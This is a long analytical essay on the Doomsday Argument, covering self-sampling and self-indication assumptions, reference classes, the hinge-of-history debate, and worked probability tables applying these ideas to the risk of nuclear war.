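In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom quotes an example in which your boss asks whether an urn contains ten balls or a million. You take the balls out one by one and have counted seven when the boss returns for an answer. You can say only that there are at least seven balls, which would be true in either case, so the count is no evidence for either number.

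Bostrom replies that this depends on when the boss is likely to return. If every count up to the urn's total is equally likely, a count of seven favours the small urn by 100,000 to 1. If the boss always returns after seven balls, Sowers is right. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007) reduces Sowers's example to a probability model and finds it identical to one Dieks had already proposed.

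In human history, the boss's return corresponds to whatever makes people think about their birth rank. To do this they need probability theory and population statistics, and nuclear weapons gave them a reason to worry about extinction. If these conditions always arise after about 100 billion births and people soon lose interest, anyone who thinks about their rank will have a low one, however long humanity lasts. But if people keep thinking about it as long as humanity lasts, most of those who do so in a long history will have high ranks, and a low rank is again evidence of a short history.

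Bostrom's main reply is that SSA is only a rule for how confident to be, not a description of a physical lottery. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he writes, "We don't postulate a time-travelling stochastic stork!" A real lottery would require something like the time traveller in *Solving the Doomsday argument*, who chooses people at random from all of history. Being chosen would then be a bad sign for the future.

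To show that timing makes no difference, Bostrom imagines a machine that tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered cells on tails or a hundred on heads. In one version they all live on the same day. In the other, the machine creates one person each day and kills them before creating the next, so the day determines the cell number. In both versions, people don't learn their cell number until noon. The connection between day and cell doesn't help someone who knows neither. Under SSA, a person who learns that they are in cell 7 should raise the probability of tails from 1/2 to 10/11 in both versions.

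This answers Sowers, but it also relies on a period of ignorance that we never had. Bostrom thinks the person in cell 7 could reasonably still give each side of the coin a probability of 1/2. He adopts a stronger form of SSA that samples *observer-moments*, short stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. This allows a separate reference class for people who know they are in one of the first ten cells but are still unsure about the coin. A tenth of that class is in cell 7 whichever way the coin landed, so being in cell 7 is no evidence about the coin. Bostrom thinks people alive now differ from people in the distant future at least as much as this class differs from those outside it. He concludes that the doomsday argument is inconclusive, because reasonable people can choose different reference classes. Those who choose the narrower class keep their ordinary estimates of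 the risk of nuclear war and other dangers.

### Testing the assumption

Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, objects that a sampling assumption is a claim about the world, so evidence can count against it. Leslie had defended the urn model by pointing out that we use such models all the time. If Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike none, we ask how likely that would be if chance alone had picked the driver each time. Sober accepts this example because drivers have tendencies to cause accidents, but he argues that nothing has a tendency to assign people to centuries.

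Sober also tests the predictions of Gott's rule. It implies that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last more than another 1,950, which Sober doubts. It also implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones, whereas the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that the age of a genus or family made no difference to its risk of extinction. The rule does better with Broadway shows. Of the 44 that were running when Gott listed them in 1993, 38 had closed by the start of 2002. When Gott made his list, 20 of those 38 were in the first half of their run and 18 in the second, about what random sampling would produce. These results support Sober's view that one has to check the assumption case by case.

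His test of Leslie's version is less successful. Sober joined a coin collectors' association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. He argues that if joining dates were random draws from an organisation's lifetime, among surviving organisations of the same age, those he joined earlier should tend to close earlier. There is no sign of such a pattern, but Leslie's assumption doesn't predict one. Suppose two clubs are 100 years old, and each will last either 200 or 1,000 years in total. The chance of joining in year 40 is one in 200 if the club has the shorter lifetime and one in 1,000 if it has the longer one. The chances are the same for year 90. Both dates favour the shorter lifetime by five to one, so the order of joining is irrelevant. For the same reason, the exact birth rank drops out of the doomsday calculation.

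Sober is still right that no mechanism places people in time. Anyone who answers, as Bostrom does, that SSA is only a rule for setting one's confidence has to explain why we should follow it when we know the date.

### Could a Cro-Magnon have used the argument?

A Cro-Magnon who understood probability could have used the Doomsday Argument to conclude that humanity would soon die out, and he would have been wrong. Bostrom accepts this in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* but denies that it refutes the argument, since any probabilistic method misleads some people. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right.

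Korb and Oliver object that the success rate can be much lower. In a population of 1,000, if each person predicts that the total will be at most twice their own rank, only 501 are right. Bostrom replies that this is the least favourable bet a believer would accept. If everyone instead predicts at most three times their rank, 667 are right.

These success rates follow from arithmetic and hold however long humanity lasts, but they don't show whether we are among the people who guess wrong. Those people are all born early in human history, so if 200 trillion humans will ever live, all 117 billion people born by 2022 would be wrong to guess that they are not in the first tenth. The Cro-Magnon could also have noticed that nobody he knew had a weapon capable of killing everyone. That was a better reason to expect a long future than his birth rank was to expect a short one, and people in the nuclear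 age no longer have it.

### How the reference class changes the shift

The effect of the reference class can be calculated from Bostrom's two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and his 5% prior for the smaller one. The count for the nuclear age starts in 1950, after about 108 billion births, because leaving out the previous five years makes almost no difference.

| Reference class | Members if 200 billion people ever live | Members if 200 trillion ever live | Factor favouring the smaller total | 5% becomes |
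|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 98% |
| Everyone born since 1950 | 92 billion | 199.9 trillion | 2,170 | 99% |
| People born under the threat of nuclear war, if it ends with the 200 billionth birth | 92 billion | 92 billion | 1 | 5% |
| People who ask the question, always one in 10,000 of those born since 1950 | 9.2 million | 20 billion | 2,170 | 99% |
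| The same, but one in 10 million after the 200 billionth birth | 9.2 million | 29 million | 3.2 | 14% |

Leaving out everyone born before 1950 makes the shift larger, because it removes more than half of the smaller total and hardly any of the larger one. It also makes the prior easier to state. Everyone in the class knows that nuclear weapons exist, so an estimate can take them into account without revealing one's place in the class. The estimate still can't include this year's arsenals or the expiry of New START, which would reveal the date.

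The shift disappears if the reference class contains only people who live under the threat of nuclear war and the threat ends at the same point on both hypotheses. If the class instead contains only people who ask the question, the shift depends on how many people will ask it in the distant future, which nobody knows.

With a narrow class, the argument also becomes mainly a prediction that people will stop asking the question, rather than that humanity will end soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a short history and a 95% chance of a long one, and that in a long one people are equally likely to keep asking at the present rate or to stop after the 200 billionth birth. Updating on being one of the people who ask raises the chance of a short history only from 5% to 9.5%. The chance that humanity survives and loses interest in the question rises from 47.5% to about 90%.

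### A question for any century

We can be typical of the people who ask a question only if the question suits any period, so Garisto prefers to ask whether the world will last $K$ times its present age. "Will our civilization last another 100 years?" doesn't suit every period, because a century is a tenth of the history of a civilisation 1,000 years old and a thousandth of the history of one 100,000 years old. One still has to decide when the world began. Garisto's possible starting points include the origin of the planet (about a billion years ago), of our species (about 100,000 years ago), of civilisation (about 10,000 years ago), and of the period in which people have asked Bayesian questions like this one (about 40 years ago).

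The danger of nuclear war doesn't scale with any of these ages. A civilisation 10,000 years old that lasts 1% longer survives about another century. In the earlier example with two hazard rates, the chance of nuclear war in the following century was 10% in 1850, 53% in 1945 and 39% in 2026, although the question was practically the same each time.

Measuring age from 1945 doesn't help. With the same hazard rates, the chance that the time since 1945 without nuclear war would double was 90% in 1950, which required five more years, and 92% in late 1962, which required seventeen. In 2026 it is 67%, and doubling requires 81 more years. Gott's rule would give 50% in all three years. Garisto's question has the same answer in every period only if the danger is inversely proportional to age, as it is under Gott's rule. Nuclear danger doesn't follow that pattern, so the answer depends on the period.

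### Doomsday Redux

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present "the time of perils", when a species can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. The philosopher Derek Parfit called our time "the hinge of history". Leslie too expected the danger to pass in about 150 years. If they are right, people of the nuclear age are unusual in how much depends on them.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) uses this idea to build a new doomsday argument, Doomsday Redux, which replaces birth rank with importance.

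1. We live in a period of unusually high risk. A much longer period will follow, in which humanity is either extinct or almost perfectly safe.
2. A person's importance is the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them could make to the total value of human history. It depends on what they could do, not on what they achieve.
3. People in the dangerous period can change the chance of extinction, for instance by campaigning for nuclear disarmament. Nothing that people can do in the safe period matters nearly as much. Earlier people may have influenced the future too, but they couldn't predict how.
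4. Ten billion people live in the dangerous period. If humanity then dies out, after 100 billion births in all, they are the most important 10% of humans. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, they are the most important 0.01%.
5. Under SSA, being one of those people is therefore a thousand times more probable if humanity dies out.

A 5% prior probability of extinction again becomes 98%. The 10 billion cancels out, so the shift depends only on the ratio of the two totals, as it does with birth rank.

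Mogensen thinks the older argument fails but this one doesn't. He starts with SIA, which favours larger populations. Before you consider your birth rank, you already know "I am here now", and on either hypothesis exactly one person is at that place and time. Under SSA, that knowledge favours the smaller population and cancels the effect of SIA. It also implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives, so learning your exact rank gives you no further evidence about which hypothesis is true. But it doesn't imply that you are more important than those later people. He concludes that your importance is additional evidence for the smaller population, and that SIA can't offset it because its effect has already been cancelled.

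The numbers in his example don't support this. If you know that people occupy your place and time on either hypothesis, you know you are among the first 100 billion humans. The 10 billion important people all belong to that group, whether or not anyone comes later. Your chance of being one of them is therefore 10% on both hypotheses, and learning that you are important favours neither.

Being important would be further evidence for someone who didn't know that the important people come early. If important people could live at any time, an early person would have a 10% chance of being important in the short history and a 0.01% chance in the long one. But the first premise puts the dangerous period before the long safe one, and anyone who accepts that premise because of nuclear weapons has already used information about when the danger occurs.

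### Ways to resist it

*Doomsday rings twice* also considers how someone who accepts the reasoning might avoid its conclusion. They could deny that the danger will end, which would make our situation ordinary. But if the risk of extinction stayed at 15% a century, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000. They could also suppose that the risk will rise again in the very distant future, when the stars go out. Our level of danger could then be typical, but our importance would still be unusual, because far fewer future lives would be at stake at that point.

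Mogensen leans towards a third answer, that we have almost no power over humanity's long-term survival. If so, we are not especially important, and our position is not surprising. He isn't sure whether this would make efforts to reduce the risk less worthwhile.

Some people very likely have such power over nuclear war. Arkhipov may have had it aboard the Soviet submarine in 1962. But only a few leaders and officers have it, not all 10 billion people in Mogensen's example. Most people in the nuclear age can therefore regard themselves as fairly unimportant without supposing that everyone is powerless.

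### The most influential time

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, starts from the same improbability but doubts our importance instead of our survival. He examines the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. If there will be a hundred trillion people, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and he thinks informal arguments about dangerous technologies fall far short of this.

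He also finds the claim "fishy". If a shuffled pack were dealt in perfect order, one should suspect that nobody had shuffled it, and here one should likewise suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong. People easily overrate their own time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the low prior takes a vast future for granted. Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If $N$ is the number of people still to come, including those now alive, in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of $1/N$, not one divided by the average of $N$:

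$$P(\text{among the million most influential})=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\right].$$

Even a small chance of early extinction dominates this average. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the prior is at least one in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's one in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people. The correction is right, but nearly all of the extra probability comes from histories that end early, and it is still as improbable as before that someone is both highly influential and has a vast future ahead.

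MacAskill accepts that some facts make our time special. We all live on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce $10^{19}$ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth also brings dangerous inventions sooner. Toby Ord has proposed a prior that gives early people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill objects that the prior's results depend heavily on the reference class and that it would have placed the most influential people in the past.

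He adds that influence has so far grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 could do almost nothing about the risk of extinction, and people in the coming centuries will probably know much more than we do. Mogensen points out that this makes us more influential than everyone before us, which is also improbable under SSA before we consider the evidence. For nuclear danger, however, we have direct evidence of a change, since nobody could have started or prevented a nuclear war in 1600. This is much weaker evidence that our time differs from the next few centuries, when people may still have nuclear weapons and may know more about how to avoid using them.

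## A calculation that keeps the date and the risks together

Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons will threaten humanity for a few more decades or for as long as there are people. Someone who separates the date from the dangers averages over such possibilities to get one prior, then takes the birth rank into account. The alternative is a single calculation that keeps the possibilities separate. Each hypothesis $H$ then describes the danger in every calendar year, past and future, for example none in 1900, a great deal in October 1962 and very little after 2100. Such a hypothesis is the same whether someone considers it in 1900 or 2026, so nobody has to forget the date to state it.

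Each path of danger makes some totals for the number of humans more probable than others. Someone with birth rank $r$ can give every combination of a path $H$ and a total $N\ge r$ a weight. Under SSA with a single inhabited world, and under SIA, the weights are

$$W_{\text{SSA}}(H,N)=\frac{P(H)\,P(N\mid H)}{N},\qquad W_{\text{SIA}}(H,N)=P(H)\,P(N\mid H).$$

Totals below $r$ get a weight of zero. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities.

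$P(H)$ is the probability of a path before taking humanity's survival into account. $P(N\mid H)$ is the probability, over the whole of history, that this path leads to a total of $N$. If humanity would probably have died out in the 1960s on a given path, most of that path's probability falls on totals below $r$, where the weight is zero, so the path becomes less credible. The calculation therefore needs no separate step to count survival as evidence.

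Under SSA, the chance of having a particular rank is $1/N$, hence the division by $N$. Treating the rank as a separate piece of evidence gives the same result. As Brewer and colleagues point out, if Alice's description leaves out her rank, there are $N$ places where she might appear, which multiplies the weight by $N$. Learning her rank then divides it by $N$ again. SIA adds another factor of $N$, which cancels the division for the reasons given earlier.

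Kopf, Krtous and Page, in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), trace the disagreement to two priors that are easy to confuse. Our early position reduces the chance that we find ourselves in a history with a very large total number of people, but not the more basic chance that a history has such a total, which doesn't assume that we are in it.

### Passing danger and lasting danger

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under "passing danger", which resembles Sagan's "time of perils", the chance of an early end from now on is 10%, and under "lasting danger" it is 90%. An early end means a total of 130 billion humans ever born, which the world would reach in about a century at the present birth rate. Otherwise the total is ten times as large, 1.3 trillion, which would take about nine thousand years.

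Someone who separates the date from the risks averages 10% and 90% to get a prior of 50% for an early end. The birth rank is ten times as probable if the smaller total is correct, so SSA raises the probability of an early end to 91%. SIA leaves it at 50%.

This leaves out the chance, under each hypothesis, that humanity would survive to 2026. If the danger is passing, nuclear weapons may have been extremely dangerous while they were new and leaders had no experience of them. If it is lasting, they may have been fairly safe so far and become more dangerous later, as more states acquire them. Suppose the chance of surviving to 2026 was 0.3 if the danger is passing and 0.9 if it is lasting. The table multiplies the prior by this chance and by the chance of each outcome. For SSA, it then divides by the total number of people, in units of 130 billion.

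| Hypothesis and outcome | Calculation | Weight under SIA | Weight under SSA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Passing danger, early end | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0150 |
| Passing danger, long future | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.0135 |
| Lasting danger, early end | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.4050 |
| Lasting danger, long future | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| Sum | | 0.600 | 0.4380 |
| Probability of an early end | | 0.420/0.600 = 70% | 0.420/0.438 = 96% |

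The answer changes again if the chances of reaching the present are reversed. Passing danger might mean that nuclear weapons were never very dangerous and soon won't be dangerous at all, while lasting danger means that they have been a serious threat since 1945 and will remain one. If the chance of reaching the present is 0.9 under passing danger and 0.3 under lasting danger, the probability of an early end is 30% under SIA and 81% under SSA.

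| Chance of reaching the present (passing, lasting) | Early end, SIA | Early end, SSA | Lasting danger, SIA | Lasting danger, SSA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 50% | 91% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 70% | 96% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 30% | 81% | 25% | 61% |

SSA makes lasting danger more probable in every row. The division by $N$ does not involve danger directly, but it favours small totals, which are more common if the danger lasts. Brewer and colleagues remark that unknown quantities are normally linked in this way in such problems, so evidence about one often changes beliefs about another. In the last row, humanity's survival favours passing danger by three to one, but someone who accepts SSA still concludes that the danger will probably last.

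### When separation does no harm

The separated calculation gives the right answer if all the hypotheses made survival to the present equally likely. Otherwise it can err in either direction. For any number of hypotheses, let $s$ be the chance of reaching the present on a given hypothesis, and $q$ the chance of an early end from now on. If $\bar s$ and $\bar q$ are their averages under the prior, the probability of an early end after taking survival into account, but before any division by $N$, is

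$$\bar q+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,q)}{\bar s}.$$

The covariance is positive if the hypotheses under which survival was likely also predict danger ahead. In the first version of the example, the covariance is 0.12 and $\bar s$ is 0.6, so the correction is +20 percentage points. In the reversed version, it is −20. If $s$ and $q$ vary but are uncorrelated, the correction is zero, so separation also causes no error in that case.

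Surviving the nuclear age could be bad news. Survival is evidence against any hypothesis on which the *past* was very dangerous, but this is reassuring about the future only if past and future danger are correlated. The gamma calculation for the years since 1945 built in this correlation by giving both periods a common underlying level of danger. Anyone who believes, like Garisto, that the danger was greatest when the weapons were new should be less reassured. If the early danger was that great, humanity was lucky to survive it, so survival makes it more credible that the danger was never that great.

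The size of this correction depends on what counts as survival. It is tiny if only extinction would have stopped us from being here. Suppose the past risk of extinction was the tournament experts' 0.007% a year if the danger is passing, and ten times that if it is lasting. The 50% then falls only to 49%.

But we also know that there has been no nuclear war, which is much stronger evidence. Hellman puts the risk of such a war between a third of a percent and 3% a year. The chance of avoiding one for 81 years is 76% at the low end of that range and 9% at the high end. These chances differ by a factor of more than eight, so a threefold difference like that between 0.3 and 0.9 is quite modest.

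The condition $N\ge r$ doesn't capture this evidence. Suppose a war in 1950 had reduced the world to 100 million people with 3.5 million births a year. About 108 billion people had been born by then, so the 117 billionth would have been born around the year 4500. That history includes someone with our birth rank, but no one in it remembers 2026 as we do. The calculation should therefore replace $P(N\mid H)$ with $P(N,E\mid H)$, where $E$ is the record of events up to 2026, including the absence of a nuclear war. The chances of 0.3 and 0.9 are then the probabilities of that record under each hypothesis.

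The opposite mistake is to count survival twice. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, argues that our probability judgments usually take our position in time into account already. An analyst who says in 2026 that an early end has a probability of 70% has normally considered the decades without nuclear war. Treating the analyst's updated probability for each hypothesis as a prior and multiplying by the chances of survival again would change the 70% to 82%. In the reversed version, 30% would become 18%.

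The joint calculation therefore weakens one complaint against the doomsday argument. A believer in SSA can accept that an estimate of nuclear risk made in 2026 contains the date. They can treat the estimate as already including $P(H)$, survival and the rest of the record, and then divide by $N$ once. In the example, this turns 70% into 96%, as in the table. People still disagree about whether to divide by $N$ at all. Those who accept SIA, or Thomas's rule about known chances, don't divide, and keep the analyst's figure.

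### If other civilisations face the same danger

Dividing by $N$ also assumes that there is only one inhabited world. Suppose instead that there are many, that the danger is either passing for all of them or lasting for all of them, and that each civilisation is certain to reach our stage under either hypothesis. The average civilisation then has $0.1\times1+0.9\times10=9.1$ times as many members as a short-lived one if the danger is passing, and 1.9 times as many if it is lasting. Under SSA, someone who is early in their civilisation's history should therefore favour lasting danger by 9.1 to 1.9, which gives it a probability of 83%, the same as with a single world.

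But the probability of an early end is now 76% rather than 91%. Each hypothesis includes civilisations of both sizes, so an early rank is no reason to change the 10% or the 90%. The rank changes only how much one believes each hypothesis, so the probability of an early end is $0.83\times0.9+0.17\times0.1$, or about 0.76.

McCutcheon, in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, sees it as an advantage of this kind of calculation that the answer always stays within the range of chances one initially thought possible. With a single world, the answer can fall outside that range. The 91% is higher than the chance of an early end on either hypothesis, and someone certain of lasting danger would move from 90% to 99%, even though they had no doubts about the danger for the evidence to resolve.

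The difference grows with the size of the long total. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) assume that long-lived civilisations have a million times as many members as short-lived ones, and treat every possible share of long-lived civilisations as equally probable. Our chance of being in a long-lived civilisation is then 50% before we take our early position into account and 7% afterwards. With a single world, the chance would fall from 50% to about one in a million.

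### Wars that leave survivors

So far, "an early end" has meant a small total number of humans, whatever the cause. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and the total would then depend on how many children they and their descendants had. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom notes that the argument is compatible with humanity surviving for an extremely long time if its population falls. He says the argument is best understood as supporting a list of possibilities, of which early extinction is only one.

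In the separated version of the example, an early end and a long future have even odds. If extinction accounts for only 10 of the 50 percentage points given to an early end, and a nuclear war with survivors for the other 40, the probabilities under SIA stay at 10% for extinction, 40% for a war with survivors and 50% for a long future without one. Under SSA they depend on the eventual total number of people after the war.

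| Births after a war with survivors | Eventual total | Extinction | War with survivors | Long future without war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very few, and humanity slowly dies out | 130 billion | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| Few, but for a very long time | 260 billion | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Numbers recover completely | 1.3 trillion | 53% | 21% | 26% |

In the middle row, a population of 100 million with 3.5 million births a year would last about 40,000 years. In the future without war, all the births occur within 9,000 years, less than a quarter of that time. SSA still favours the future after the war by five to one, because the odds depend on the number of people and not the number of years.

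The probability that there will be a nuclear war with survivors also varies, from 73% in the top row to 21% in the bottom row, although the ordinary estimate is 40% in every row. Someone who accepted SSA and then learned that farming would recover quickly after a nuclear war would have to conclude that such a war was less likely, even though nothing about missiles, leaders or alliances had changed. This is as strange as Olum's supernova, which becomes less probable because people plan to colonise space in response to it.

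Survivors of such a war who used the argument would have birth ranks only slightly higher than ours, but they would know that the war had left the birth rate tiny. For them, a small total number of humans ever born would no longer require an early extinction.

### A present risk that everyone knows

Now suppose the risk for the present century is known to be exactly 5%, and the hypotheses disagree only about what comes later. Survival to the present can't change the 5%, because both hypotheses agree on it, so the covariance is zero. One can then estimate the risk first and bring in the birth rank afterwards without error. Northcott would say that the known figure trumps any other estimate, and Thomas would also leave it at 5%.

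SSA still changes it, by an amount that depends on the later centuries. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, the total will be 1.3 trillion if the danger is passing and 260 billion if it is lasting. If humanity goes extinct this century, the total is again 130 billion.

- If everyone is certain that the danger will pass, the weights are 0.05 for extinction this century and 0.95/10 for survival. The risk rises from 5% to 34%.
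- If everyone is certain that the danger will last, survival has a weight of 0.95/2, and the risk rises only to 10%.
- If both are equally probable, the risk rises to 15%.

So the estimated danger in this century rises as later centuries get safer. A treaty that abolished nuclear weapons from 2100 onwards would raise the estimated danger before 2100, even if it had no effect on anyone's behaviour until then. A defender of SSA can answer that the treaty would not cause any extra danger, and that our birth rank would be evidence that humanity won't live to benefit from it. This answer is consistent, but it means a government could not assess the risk of the next few decades without estimating how many people will live thousands of years from now.

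### The numbers that matter most

Under SSA with one world, the most important number is the ratio of the long total to the short one. A ratio of ten is very cautious. Neal points out that the doomsday shift would be large even if people spread only through the solar system, and Gerig and colleagues think the ratio could easily be a billion. At that ratio, an early end is practically certain in all three versions of passing and lasting danger, almost regardless of how dangerous nuclear weapons have been or will be. Someone could avoid this conclusion only by giving an early end a prior probability of around one in a billion or less.

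Under SIA the ratio drops out, and the result depends on the danger itself. The most important questions are then how closely past and future danger are connected and what prior to give lasting danger. Historians can help estimate how likely the world was to get through 1962, but their research can't determine whether the same causes will operate in 2200. If both hypotheses made survival equally likely, lowering the prior for lasting danger from 50% to 20% reduces the chance of an early end from 50% to 26% under SIA, but only from 91% to 78% under SSA.

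Some of the numbers are fairly secure. The count of births so far is rough, but the imprecision hardly affects the result. There has certainly been no nuclear war since 1945, and anyone who specifies a yearly risk can calculate how likely that was.

Forecasts of the remaining danger are much less reliable. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points. That average does not show how much experts disagree, with estimates for AI alone ranging from 0% to almost 100%. Near-extinction also covers outcomes with very different implications under SSA, depending on whether the survivors' numbers recover.

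Nobody knows how many people would live in a long future or can say with confidence which of them belong in the reference class. Bostrom stresses that changing the prior doesn't solve the second problem, because different reference classes lead to conflicting answers under any prior.

The number of threats still to come may be the hardest figure to supply. Gerig and colleagues note that before the 1930s no one could have imagined the threat of nuclear war, so a list of dangers drawn up in 1900 would have been too short. They first assume a known number of independent threats and treat every possible share of civilisations surviving each threat as equally probable. With three threats, the chance of a long future is one in eight before taking birth rank into account. If there are many civilisations, and a long-lived one has a million times as many people in total as a short-lived one, taking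 birth rank into account lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

They then suppose that half of all civilisations survive each threat and that the number of threats is unknown. They compare two priors for that number, each with an average of about three. In one, the probability of larger numbers falls very quickly, like the tail of a bell curve. In the other, each additional threat is three-quarters as probable as the one before. Before any adjustment for birth rank, the chance of a long future is about 40% under both priors. (The paper prints 80%, but its formulas give half that.) After it, with a ratio of a billion, the chance falls to between 2% and 3% under the bell-curve prior and to about four in a million under the other. The priors differ mainly in the probability that civilisations face ten, twenty or thirty threats, and the only civilisation anyone has observed is still facing its first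 few.
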